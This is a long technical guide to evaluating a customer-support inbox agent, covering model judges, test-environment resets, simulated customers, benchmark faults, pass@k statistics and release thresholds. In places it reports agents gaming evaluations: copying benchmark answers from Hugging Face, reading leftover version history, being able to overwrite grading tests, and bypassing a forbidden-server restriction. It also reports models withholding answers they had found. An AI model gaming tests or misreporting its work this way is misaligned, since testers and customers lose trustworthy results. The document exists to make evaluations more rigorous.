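The inbox agent could surprise its testers in a similar way. Suppose billing staff opened a general ticket this morning because the card processor charged 40 customers twice. An agent that adds the customer's order to that ticket may serve her better than one that opens a new ticket, but the checks above require exactly one new ticket and forbid changes to old ones. Reading a sample of failed trials is the only reliable way to find such cases, and Anthropic says it does not take scores at face value until someone has done so.

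### Where a model still has to judge

Code can check more of the inbox agent's reply than of most chatbots' replies, because the agent's reply is a record in the mail system. Code can confirm that one email went to the right address and quotes the right ticket number, but it can't reliably tell whether the email promises a refund, blames the customer or reveals something about another account, since each of these can be phrased in many ways.

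ThinkingBox uses a model as judge for 30 of its 507 tasks, including some in which the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. It doesn't check the agent's final message in the other 477, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly can pass. Li and colleagues accept this to keep variation in a model's verdicts out of the main score. That would be a bad choice for the inbox agent, because a customer who reads that her refund is on its way, when the ticket only asks staff to look into it, will be angry when the money doesn't arrive.

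Banerjee and colleagues use a judge on 402 tasks but restrict what it can decide. It sees the user's request, the criteria and the agent's visible messages, but not the tool calls or records. For each criterion, it answers yes or no and quotes the words that support its answer. A program then checks that the quotation appears in the conversation. The prompt labels the conversation as untrusted data to keep an agent's message from rewriting the criteria. The judge can't override the other checks, so a polished reply can't make up for a missing payment.

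To calibrate this judge, three people rated 108 of its decisions, with two raters for each. The sample contained more failures than usual so that there would be enough to compare. The raters saw what the judge had seen but not its verdict.

| Judge's verdict | Both raters passed it | Both raters failed it | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (57) | 54 | 0 | 3 |
| Fail (51) | 4 | 38 | 9 |

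The two raters agreed on 96 of the 108 decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 92 of those 96. In the other four, it failed replies that both raters had passed. It never passed a reply that both had failed, which would be the more dangerous mistake for a company. The raters disagreed with each other on 11% of the replies, so nobody should expect a judge to disagree with a person much less often than that.

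These results apply only to the meaning of replies. The same kind of judge passed the run with the second checkout and reported no contradiction in it, although the agent had told the customer that a real payment it had made was invented.

The judge in Microsoft's benchmark STATE-Bench reads the full record of a run and decides whether the agent followed the policy, including rules that are hard to express in code. Banerjee and colleagues object that a fluent explanation by the agent could hide an error, though they did not measure how often that happens. EmailBench's judge reads a shortened list of tool calls. Singh and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with those of experts, and it ran on the same model service as one of the agents it rated, so it may have favoured that agent. Both problems make EmailBench's scores less certain, particularly for the 43 tasks that have no code checks.

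Anthropic advises developers to write a clear rubric, use a separate judge for each quality they want to rate, and let each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. For the inbox agent, one judge could answer only the question "Does this email state or imply that the customer will get her money back?" The support team could collect a hundred replies, including some edited to contain such a promise, and have two people label each one separately. If the two often disagree, the question needs rewording before the team uses the labels to assess the judge. Once the labels are settled, the team can count the promises the judge missed and repeat the comparison whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

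## Whether the test environment can be trusted

If the inbox agent fails the double-charge task in all eight trials, the model may have chosen badly, but a fault in the simulated customer, the fake ticketing system, the task or the grader could also make a good agent fail. Faults in these parts can also make a bad agent pass, so each part needs its own test.

| Where the fault is | Example | Test that exposes it |
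|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A ticket from the last trial is still open | Run a scripted trial, reset, and compare the records with the original ones |
| Simulated customer | It gives an order number that nobody supplied | Search its messages for numbers that appear in neither its instructions nor the conversation |
| Fake service | Its search never returns closed tickets | Run the same checks against the fake and the real service |
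| Task | It requires a refund, but the agent has no refund tool | Run a scripted solution and see whether it passes |
| Grader | It accepts a run in which nothing happened | Grade an agent that does nothing, and runs with deliberate mistakes |
| Agent | The model opens the ticket on the café's account | If all the tests above pass, read the transcript to find the mistake |

Test services also crash and time out, and benchmarks differ in how they count those trials. Li and colleagues count them as failures in ThinkingBox, which lowers an agent's score for faults it didn't cause. Banerjee and colleagues leave them out and report the share of tasks that received a valid grade. That seems fairer, but it could inflate the score of an agent that times out because it is making no progress, so they count a timeout as a failure if a person confirms that this happened.

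### How one trial affects the next

In the double-charge task, the customer has no open ticket at the start. Suppose a simple grader checks that she ends with exactly one open ticket about order 1182 and a reply that quotes the ticket number. The agent achieves this in only half of its trials, because the model sometimes leaves out a required field and doesn't try again. The tester resets the mailbox after each trial but forgets to reset the ticketing system.

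| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 after a full reset | Trial 2 with the old ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tickets at the start | None | None | 5073 |
| What the agent does | Searches, creates 5073, quotes it | Searches, leaves out a field, gets an error, replies without a number | Searches, finds 5073, quotes it |
| Open tickets at the end | 5073 | None | 5073 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Pass |

If the ticketing system isn't reset between trials, an agent that succeeds once will pass every later trial, because it only has to find the old ticket. An agent with a 50% chance of success would pass four of eight trials on average with a full reset, and about seven without one. A nightly test that requires at least seven passes out of eight should let this agent through 3.5% of the time. Without resets, the agent gets through 75% of the time, because it only needs its first success to come in trial 1 or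 2.

A grader that requires a new ticket would instead fail trial 2, where the agent rightly reuses the old one.

Several other things can carry over between trials:

- If the complaint's identifier is still on the list of processed messages, the harness skips the message and never calls the model.
- The ticketing system may cache search results. If the tester resets the database but not the cache, the search returns a ticket that no longer exists.
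- If the harness builds its idempotency key from the message's identifier, a second trial before the key expires gets the stored response for ticket 5073 and creates nothing, even if the tester has deleted 5073.
- The clock keeps running. A complaint dated December 1 may fall inside a 30-day refund period when the tester writes the task and outside it a month later. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving each task a fixed date.

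Data left in the test environment can give an agent an unfair advantage. Anthropic saw Claude gain one on some internal coding tasks by reading the version history from earlier trials. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Trials that share a machine may also all fail for the same reason, such as the machine running out of memory, so ten such failures are not ten separate pieces of evidence about the agent.

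The safest approach is to build a new environment for each trial instead of cleaning the old one. On a vendor's test account, where that may be impossible, the tester can give each trial a new customer, email address and message identifier. A short test then checks the reset:

```python
def test_reset_restores_everything():
    env = new_environment(DOUBLE_CHARGE)
    start = env.snapshot()
    run_harness(REFERENCE_SOLUTION, env.tools(), message=COMPLAINT)
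    assert env.snapshot() != start
    env.reset()
    assert env.snapshot() == start
```

The first assertion confirms that the snapshot can detect a change. The snapshot has to include the search index, stored keys, clock and harness records as well as the tickets, and it misses anything the tester didn't think to include. Testers can therefore also run tasks in random order and compare the pass rate of first trials with that of later ones. A consistent gap suggests that something is carrying over between trials.

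### How a simulated customer works

A customer may write only "You charged me twice", so the agent has to ask which order she means. No scripted reply would suit every question an agent might ask, so testers often have a language model play the customer.

In ThinkingBox, the customer's first message is always the same, and the simulator writes up to ten more. Li and colleagues give the simulator a private list of facts for the task, the conversation so far, and the agent's latest message. For the double charge, the facts might be the order number, the amount and the date. The simulator should reveal a fact only when the agent asks for it, copy names and numbers exactly, and write "I don't know" if it can't answer.

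The customer simulator receives only what a customer would see, so tool calls, tool results, database records and the grader's checks stay hidden. If it had access to the checks, it might mention an account number that no customer would know and so help the agent pass. Banerjee and colleagues restrict their simulator in the same way.

In ThinkingBox, the customer simulator is instructed not to take facts from the agent's latest message, but it may use the conversation history, which includes that message. If an agent wrongly writes "I see two charges for order 1128", the simulated customer might confirm that number.

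### How often simulators make things up

Li and colleagues audited 19,390 of the simulator's messages from conversations with 15 agents. They counted a message as ungrounded if it contradicted the available facts or made an unsupported claim that could affect the task, such as an invented order number. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, judged each message separately, then debated the 500 on which they disagreed. The models flagged 1,227 messages (6.3%) as ungrounded and left 57 unresolved.

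Two people then judged 120 of the messages without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with the models on all 60 unflagged messages, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 flagged ones and the other only 30. The true rate may therefore be closer to 3% than 6%, though 60 unflagged messages are too few to show that the models rarely missed anything. The audit is also lenient in that it doesn't flag an invented claim again when the simulator repeats it.

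The rate varied widely between agents. It was 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B, 19.2% with Mistral-Large-3 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2, and the last two accounted for half of all flags. Every agent faced the same simulator, so the agents probably provoked these errors, perhaps by asking for details the simulator didn't have. If so, deleting flagged trials would remove more of the failures of agents that ask needless questions. Correcting the simulator and running all the agents again is better.

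Banerjee and colleagues describe a trial that failed after the simulator invented a fact. A customer asked for the status of an order, and the agent, Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN that it did not need. The task contained no PIN, but the simulator made one up, 8274. The agent tried it 18 times, and the service refused it every time. During the trial, the agent looked up the order and saw that it had arrived, but it never told the customer, and the trial ended at its ten-minute limit. Both the simulator and the agent contributed to the failure, because the simulator kept the loop going and the agent asked for the PIN and withheld the answer.

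They also measured how much the choice of simulator affects the verdicts. Six agents each attempted 555 tasks three times with GPT-6 Luna simulating the customer and three times with Claude Haiku 5.5, for 19,980 runs in total. The last two columns give the share of paired runs of the same task that ended in different verdicts.

| Agent | Passed with Luna | Passed with Haiku 5.5 | Different verdict after changing simulator | Different verdict with the same simulator (Luna, Haiku) |
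|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 87.1% | 6.6% | 4.9%, 5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 84.3% | 9.1% | 7.2%, 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 83.8% | 10.1% | 9.5%, 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 82.9% | 8.5% | 6.2%, 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 12.9% | 9.5%, 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.6% | 78.6% | 13.5% | 9.6%, 9.6% |

Average scores hardly depended on which model simulated the customer. Individual verdicts changed more often, but mostly because repeating a run can change its outcome. The two Claude agents gained the most from having a Claude model play the customer, though chance could explain both gains.

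Both simulators followed the same instructions, so the comparison provides little evidence about difficult customers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers never misremember a detail, change their minds or become uncooperative. Real customers do all three, so the inbox agent's tasks should include, for example, a customer who gives the wrong order number, 1128, and corrects it only when the agent asks.

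### Reference solutions and the agent that does nothing

A reference solution is a run that the tester knows to be correct. For the double charge, the scripted model from the component tests can produce it. If that run fails, the live model is not the cause. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task because it shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a good result. Banerjee and colleagues ran one for each of their tasks, starting from a fresh environment. But when the right response is to refuse, the solution may contain no tool calls, so its success proves little.

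Running an agent that does nothing can show whether a grader passes work that was never done. Zhu and colleagues tried this on tau-bench, whose airline tasks include deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader for these tasks only checked that the database had not changed, so an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of all airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

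Whether doing nothing should pass depends on the message. A customer whose refund the company refuses still needs an answer, so the grader should require a reply. An advertisement needs no action, so doing nothing is correct. The test should include such messages, because an agent tested only on complaints may start opening tickets for everything. Reporting the score of an agent that does nothing beside the real agent's score shows how many passes required any work.

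Anthropic says that when the best models fail a task in every one of many trials (100, for example), the task itself is most often broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce research results. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were random, so agents could not reproduce them exactly. With these problems corrected and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. In a benchmark by the evaluation group METR, some tasks asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it, which penalised models that followed the instructions.

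A task that fails in every trial may be broken, but this is weaker evidence with fewer trials or a single model. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 trials on 106 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 31. At least 75 of the tasks that Opus 5 never passed were therefore possible, since Kimi-K3 passed them at least once. A task that several strong models never pass is a better candidate for repair.

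### Faults in published benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned lessons like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025. Under the checklist, an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure, and the grader should pass a trial if and only if the agent completed the task. The checklist also covers honest reporting of a benchmark's weaknesses.

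Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | An agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (graphics code) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
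| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores wrong additions to an answer and accepts some empty ones | Scores 1.4–5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's score on those 46 tasks 28 points too low |

In SWE-Lancer, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list its files and replace them without the password.

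Zhu and colleagues also corrected CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can attack websites with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent passed even if the command never ran. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs of another type of attack, agents passed every time because they could contact a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the website into contacting it. In total, the corrections lowered scores by 33 points. Scores from before and after such a correction are not comparable, so quoted results should include the benchmark version.

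### What the logs of a large evaluation revealed

Tau-bench's airline tasks were still in use three months later, when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) included them among the nine benchmarks they ran for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The project made 21,730 runs with nine models and cost about $40,000. It used a language model to search the logs of four of the benchmarks for unusual behaviour.

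Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the tasks. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one harness for tau-bench leaked test data to the agent. They had already paid for the runs that used it and had to discard the results.

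A fourth finding concerned the wording of AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks in which agents are told not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found enough information to answer correctly but gave no answer because they weren't sure they had enough.

The agent under test can also change unnoticed. Some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name, and some resellers served compressed versions by default. An update to OpenAI's API broke several harnesses at once. If results on every task get worse on the same day, the tester should rule out such a change before blaming the latest prompt.

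A tester who reads only failed runs would miss the copied answers, because those runs passed. The tester would also miss the leftover ticket, because its only trace is a search that returns ticket 5073 in a task that should start without a ticket.

### What each stand-in leaves out

Even a clean, solvable and well-graded test environment can differ from the systems that will receive customers' mail. The table compares four options for the ticketing system.

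| | Permissions | Rate limits | Delays | Automatic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written fake | Only those the tester programs | Only those the tester programs | Only those the tester programs | Only those the tester programs |
| Tool played by a language model | Plausible, but may vary between calls | Usually none | Unrelated to the real service | Guesses |
| Vendor's sandbox | Real, but test accounts often have more rights | May differ from the live limits | Often shorter, with few records to search | Only those someone has copied from the live system |
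| Live system | Real | Real, and shared with staff | Real | Real, and they affect customers |

A language model can simulate the ticketing system by reading the tool's description and the agent's request, then writing a plausible result. The tester doesn't have to program the tool. But unless the tester adds a database, the model may return ticket 5073 in one search and omit it in the next, and the trial leaves no records to grade.

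Zheng and colleagues built E-Bench on fake services with a proper database, because live services are hard to reset, change over time and contain private data. They fill the tables in order of dependency, so a playlist can contain only songs that already exist. Scripts then correct impossible dates and wrong totals, and unit tests check the tools. If a fake service had only enough data for one task, an agent might find a ticket about order 1182 but no record of the order. The agent could reasonably decide something was wrong and leave the ticket for staff, which the tester would count as a failure.

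A fake service is good enough for testing the model's choices many times a day, as long as contract tests keep it consistent with the real one. A sandbox is better for testing permissions and automatic rules, but only if its account has the same rights as the agent's live account and an administrator has copied the live system's rules into it. An agent tested with administrator rights may pass every test and then lack permission to open tickets in the live system.

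### Dry runs, shadow runs and staged release

In a dry run, the harness runs as usual but records each write instead of sending it. The company can give the agent a few old messages and read the list of tickets and replies it would have produced.

In a shadow run, the agent processes all real incoming mail, but its writes are held back while staff continue to answer the customers. The mail includes messages that no tester would have invented, and the agent's searches run on the real ticketing system, with its permissions, limits and delays. The agent's account should have read-only access, so that a bug in the code that holds back writes cannot send an email. Even with read-only access, fetching a message may mark it as read and hide it from staff. A reviewer then compares the agent's intended actions with what staff did. The reviewer shouldn't know which version came from the agent, because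 where they differ, the staff may have made the mistake.

Staff can also spoil the comparison. Suppose they open ticket 5073 for the double charge at 9:05, and the agent processes the message at 9:10. The agent finds the ticket and decides no new one is needed, just as it did with the leftover ticket in trial 2. The agent has to run before staff act, or on a copy of the records as they were when the message arrived.

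The main limit of a shadow run is that its writes never reach outside systems. In the double-charge run, the search is real, but the harness holds back the "create ticket" request and returns a stub, such as a made-up ticket number, so that the agent can continue. The rest of the run relies on that stub. The company doesn't learn whether the ticketing system would have rejected the request, timed out, created two tickets or put the customer's other order on hold. It also doesn't learn how the customer would have responded to the agent's reply, because she never receives it.

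A staged release lets real writes through a few at a time. The company might start with writes that staff can easily correct. For example, the agent could open tickets, which staff can merge or move, but save its replies as drafts for a person to approve. Later it could send replies to one kind of complaint, then to more. At each stage, staff compare the agent's tickets with their own for duplicates, wrong accounts and complaints that customers have to repeat. They also need a way to switch the agent off at once.

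Anthropic points out that monitoring a live system catches problems only after they have reached users. Comparing two versions of an agent on real traffic takes days or weeks, and finding rare problems takes longer. If one message in 200 comes from a customer with two accounts under one address, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 messages include no such message. Each stage should therefore last for a set number of messages rather than a set number of days.

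## How many trials, and what the scores mean

One trial is weak evidence about an agent. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. A tester who ran the task only once could have reported either number. A tester who repeats the task has to decide how many trials are enough and how to combine their results.

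### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated trials:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single trial succeeds.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all k trials succeed.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of passing three trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Its chance of passing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

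A tester doesn't know the true probability and has to estimate it from *n* trials with *c* successes. The usual estimators are:

pass@1 ≈ *c* / *n*

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose the inbox agent handles the double charge correctly in 6 of 8 trials. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight trials, 20 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. Only two trials failed, so any three include at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

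Cubing the observed 75% is simpler and gives 42%, but it tends to overestimate. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, cubing the observed rate would average 47% over many eight-trial tests, while the estimator above would average the correct 42%.

For a benchmark with many tasks, the tester calculates each measure for every task and then averages the results. Averaging first can be badly misleading. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent's pass^10 is also 50%, but the second agent's is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Raising the average pass@1 to the tenth power would give about 0.1% for both.

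### What 20 trials per task revealed

Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks 20 times per model. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
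| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of passing each trial of every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. The actual figure is 47.53% because the model's results depend heavily on the task. It passed every trial or failed every trial on 347 of the 507 tasks, and passed about 60% of its trials on the other 160.

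Qwen3.8-27B is much closer to the agent that solves every task half the time. It solved nearly nine in ten tasks at least once, but only 38 tasks every time. On the 415 tasks with mixed results, it passed about 54% of its trials.

Consistent and intermittent failures call for different fixes. When an agent fails the same task 20 times, a developer can look for a missing instruction, an unclear tool description or a fault in the task, and running the agent again is unlikely to help. An agent that fails a task half the time can do it, but not reliably. Consistent failures are also easier to work around. If an inbox agent always fails on messages about cancelled orders, the company can send those to staff, but it can't do this if the agent might fail on any message.

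The average hides this difference. GPT-5.4 passed more trials than GPT-6 Astra, yet Astra passed 231 tasks every time and GPT-5.4 only 128.

For the pass^20 column, Li and colleagues use the shortcut (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which counts a task with 19 successes out of 20 as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of a task. The stricter estimator would count it as zero. Opus 5's figure is an exception, since 47.53% is exactly its share of tasks with 20 successes (241 of 507). Under the stricter estimator, Qwen3.8-27B's pass^20 is 7.5%. The simulated customer's wording also varied between trials, which may partly explain an agent's inconsistency.

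The other benchmarks used three trials per task. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.53% of tasks over three rounds, and passed 78.20% in all three. If every task had been equally likely to pass and the rounds had been independent, it would have been expected to pass 63% in all three. The model passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail between those rounds and another 15 went from fail to pass.

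Zheng and colleagues report that Kimi-K3 passed 73.8% of trials in E-Bench. It solved 87.6% of tasks in at least one of three trials and 58.8% in all three. The 58.8% is a pass^3 score and can't be compared with a pass^20 score, because passing 20 times is much harder than passing three.

### More trials are not the same as more tasks

ThinkingBox ran 10,140 trials per model. If the trials were all independent, Opus 5's score of 66.5% would have a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.9 points. But 20 successes on one hotel booking are little evidence that a model can handle an insurance claim, so this interval is much too narrow if the score is meant to describe business tasks in general.

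The remedy is to resample whole tasks. A program draws 507 tasks at random from the original 507, with repeats allowed, keeps all 20 results for each, and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

```python
def interval(tasks, score, rounds=10_000):
    # each entry in tasks holds every trial of one task
    scores = sorted(score(random.choices(tasks, k=len(tasks)))
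                    for _ in range(rounds))
    return scores[int(0.025 * rounds)], scores[int(0.975 * rounds)]
```

For Opus 5, this gives an interval of 62.8% to 70.2%, which is four times as wide. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Even unlimited trials per task would narrow the interval by only about 1%, so a tester who wants a more general result should write new tasks.

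Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of this uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard cases. In the first round of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed five more tasks than Claude Opus 5, with 50 that only Gemini passed and 45 that only Opus passed. By McNemar's test, a fair coin would split those 95 tasks at least this unevenly 68% of the time, so this round alone gives no good reason to prefer Gemini. Banerjee and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from the two later rounds, in which Gemini also finished first.

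Small improvements take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a tester needs nine full runs of the benchmark for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, if scores typically vary by 1.5 points between runs. A 95% chance requires 15 runs. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gain, so an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain requires about 36, a figure that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also quotes.

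### Fewer than one wrong ticket in 1,000

Suppose the company wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages leads to a wrong ticket. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Showing with 95% confidence that the wrong-ticket rate is below 0.1% (*p* = 0.001) requires 2,995 trials without a single wrong ticket. The eight trials used earlier in component tests would leave an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate, even if all eight succeeded.

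An agent's error rate has to be well below the claimed limit for the agent to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on 1 in 2,000 messages would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for an agent that fails on 1 in 10,000. If the tester plans for about 4,740 trials and allows one failure, the second agent's chance of passing rises to 92%. The tester must choose between these plans before starting, because extending a test after a failure makes the stated confidence too high.

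Each trial also has to use a different message, drawn at random from the kind of mail the agent will receive. Running 150 messages 20 times each gives 3,000 trials but does not support the claim. Suppose again that 1 message in 200 comes from a customer with two accounts, and that the agent always picks the wrong account. There is a 47% chance that none of the 150 messages comes from such a customer. All 3,000 trials could then succeed even though the agent would open five wrong tickets per 1,000 messages.

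The company can test a known rare risk separately. If the agent correctly handled 100 different messages from customers with two accounts, that would put the failure rate for that group below about 3%. If the group sends 1 in every 200 messages, it would then cause at most 0.15 wrong tickets per 1,000 messages. The rest of the mail still needs its own test.

Staff also have to label every message with the right account. If they mislabel 1 message in 500, about six of the 2,995 labels will be wrong, which is more mistakes than the test allows the agent. A second person should check each case where the agent and the label disagree, although this won't catch cases where both give the same wrong account.

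Most companies would spend less by having the harness reject any ticket whose account did not place the order. A few ordinary tests can check that code, and a company would then need thousands of messages only to measure the mistakes the code can't catch.

### Capability suites and regression suites

A capability suite measures what an agent can learn to do, and a regression suite checks that it can still do what it did before. Anthropic recommends filling the capability suite with tasks the agent often fails, so that there is room for improvement. The regression suite should have a pass rate near 100%, so that a drop indicates a new fault. When the agent becomes good at a capability task, the task can move to the regression suite.

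Anthropic says that 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures are enough to start with, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. For the inbox agent, a customer email that reports two problems might go in the capability suite, while the plain double charge belongs in the regression suite.

The tester should run a task again before moving it. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass eight trials in a row 43% of the time, so some tasks with a perfect record will start to fail soon after the move, even if nobody has changed the agent.

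Song would add a regression case for every production failure once it is fixed. Staff can update or retire a case when company policy changes, but never because it blocks a release. This rule is sensible, but it means the suite keeps growing, and each added case is another chance for a random failure.

### Setting a release threshold

Requiring every regression trial to pass would block most releases. If an agent runs 50 tasks five times each and has a 99% chance of passing each trial, all 250 trials will pass only 8% of the time.

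Like Red Hat, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the threshold below the expected rate, for example at 80% over 10 to 50 runs of a task that should succeed 90% of the time. How well this works depends heavily on the number of trials.

| Rule | Unchanged agent (90%) fails the test | Worse agent (70%) passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 | 7% | 38% |
| At least 40 of 50 | 1% | 8% |

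A tester can set a threshold by measuring the current version and deciding how large a drop would matter to customers. The number of trials and the passing score should keep the chances of failing a good agent and passing a worse one acceptably low. Rerunning a failed test makes a worse agent more likely to pass. With three tries at the ten-trial test, the worse agent would pass 76% of the time.

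False alarms also add up across tasks. If each of 50 tasks has its own ten-trial test, at least one will fail by chance in 97% of releases. Running fifty trials per task reduces this to 38%, which is still too high. The tester can set a stricter standard for failing any one task, or apply the threshold to the total for a group of similar tasks. A group total can hide a complete failure on one task if the others do well, so results for each task should stay visible.

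*AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the evidence doesn't settle the matter. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate with Wilson's formula:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. With 45 successes in 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive against a threshold of 85%. The same 90% rate over 200 trials is just enough to pass.

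A sequential test, which checks the results after every trial, can reach a verdict sooner. To distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, *AgentAssay* keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each success subtracts 0.118 and each failure adds 0.693. The agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89, so 20 successes in a row are enough to pass. If the agent still succeeds 90% of the time, the sequential test needs about half as many trials on average as a fixed-length test. Stopping early is legitimate here, unlike rerunning a failed test, because the limits already allow for the repeated checks.

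Forbidden actions need a different rule. Song runs each case three to five times and requires every trial to pass for safety rules, but accepts a target such as 95% of cases for ordinary quality. With five trials per case, a 95% target requires a success rate of about 99% per trial. If the inbox agent sends one customer's data to another in one trial of five, someone should find the cause before the release instead of averaging the failure into the score.

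After five trials without a leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is still 45%. The strict rule makes the team act on any leak it sees, but a pass is very weak evidence that the agent won't leak data.

### Which trials to leave out

Counting crashed or timed-out trials as failures can give a noticeably different score from leaving them out. Suppose 70 of 100 trials pass, 20 fail and 10 time out. The score is 70% if the timeouts count as failures and 78% if they are left out. Had those ten trials run to completion, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 70% to 80%.

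Leaving trials out inflates an agent's score most when trials of hard tasks are more likely to be missing. Long correspondences take more steps, so they are more likely to time out and to go wrong. An agent may also cause the rate-limit error that ends its trial, for example by calling the search tool 200 times.

When Zheng and colleagues tested Meta's Muse-Spark-1.1, Meta's content filter blocked some harmless requests, such as one to delete a certain group of friends in a game, and only 265 of the 323 tasks ran in full. They compared all models on those 265 tasks, where Muse-Spark-1.1 passed 61.6% of trials and ranked fifth of 12. This is fair to Muse-Spark-1.1, and no model gains from skipping hard tasks because all are scored on the same ones. But if the 58 missing tasks all counted as failures, its score would be about 51%. That lower score is more relevant to a company buying the model,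 because the filter comes with it.

Exclusions had almost no effect on CRM-Agent-Bench. In the first round, all 16 systems received a valid grade on all 555 tasks. Banerjee and colleagues exclude failures of the judge model but count an agent's call to a nonexistent tool as a failure.

A tester can prevent most problems by writing the exclusion rule before seeing any verdicts. A reasonable rule is to exclude and replace a trial only if the logs show that something outside the agent caused the result. The rule must apply to passes as well as failures, because a tester who looks for server errors only in failed trials will remove failures and keep lucky passes. The report should include the number of excluded trials and the score with all of them counted as failures.

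If the judge can't reach a verdict, Song counts the trial as a failure for safety rules but leaves it out of quality scores and reports it separately. This is a good compromise, because a missed data leak does much more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

### When pass^k is too harsh

*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. How a company uses the agent determines which bound is closer to the performance it will see.

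If the agent writes three draft replies and an employee picks the best, one good draft is enough, so pass@3 is the natural measure, provided the employee recognises the good draft and has time to read all three. If an employee only approves or rejects a single draft, it is better to test the agent and the reviewer together, with some deliberately wrong drafts mixed in. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches four out of five mistakes, 2% of customers will receive bad replies.

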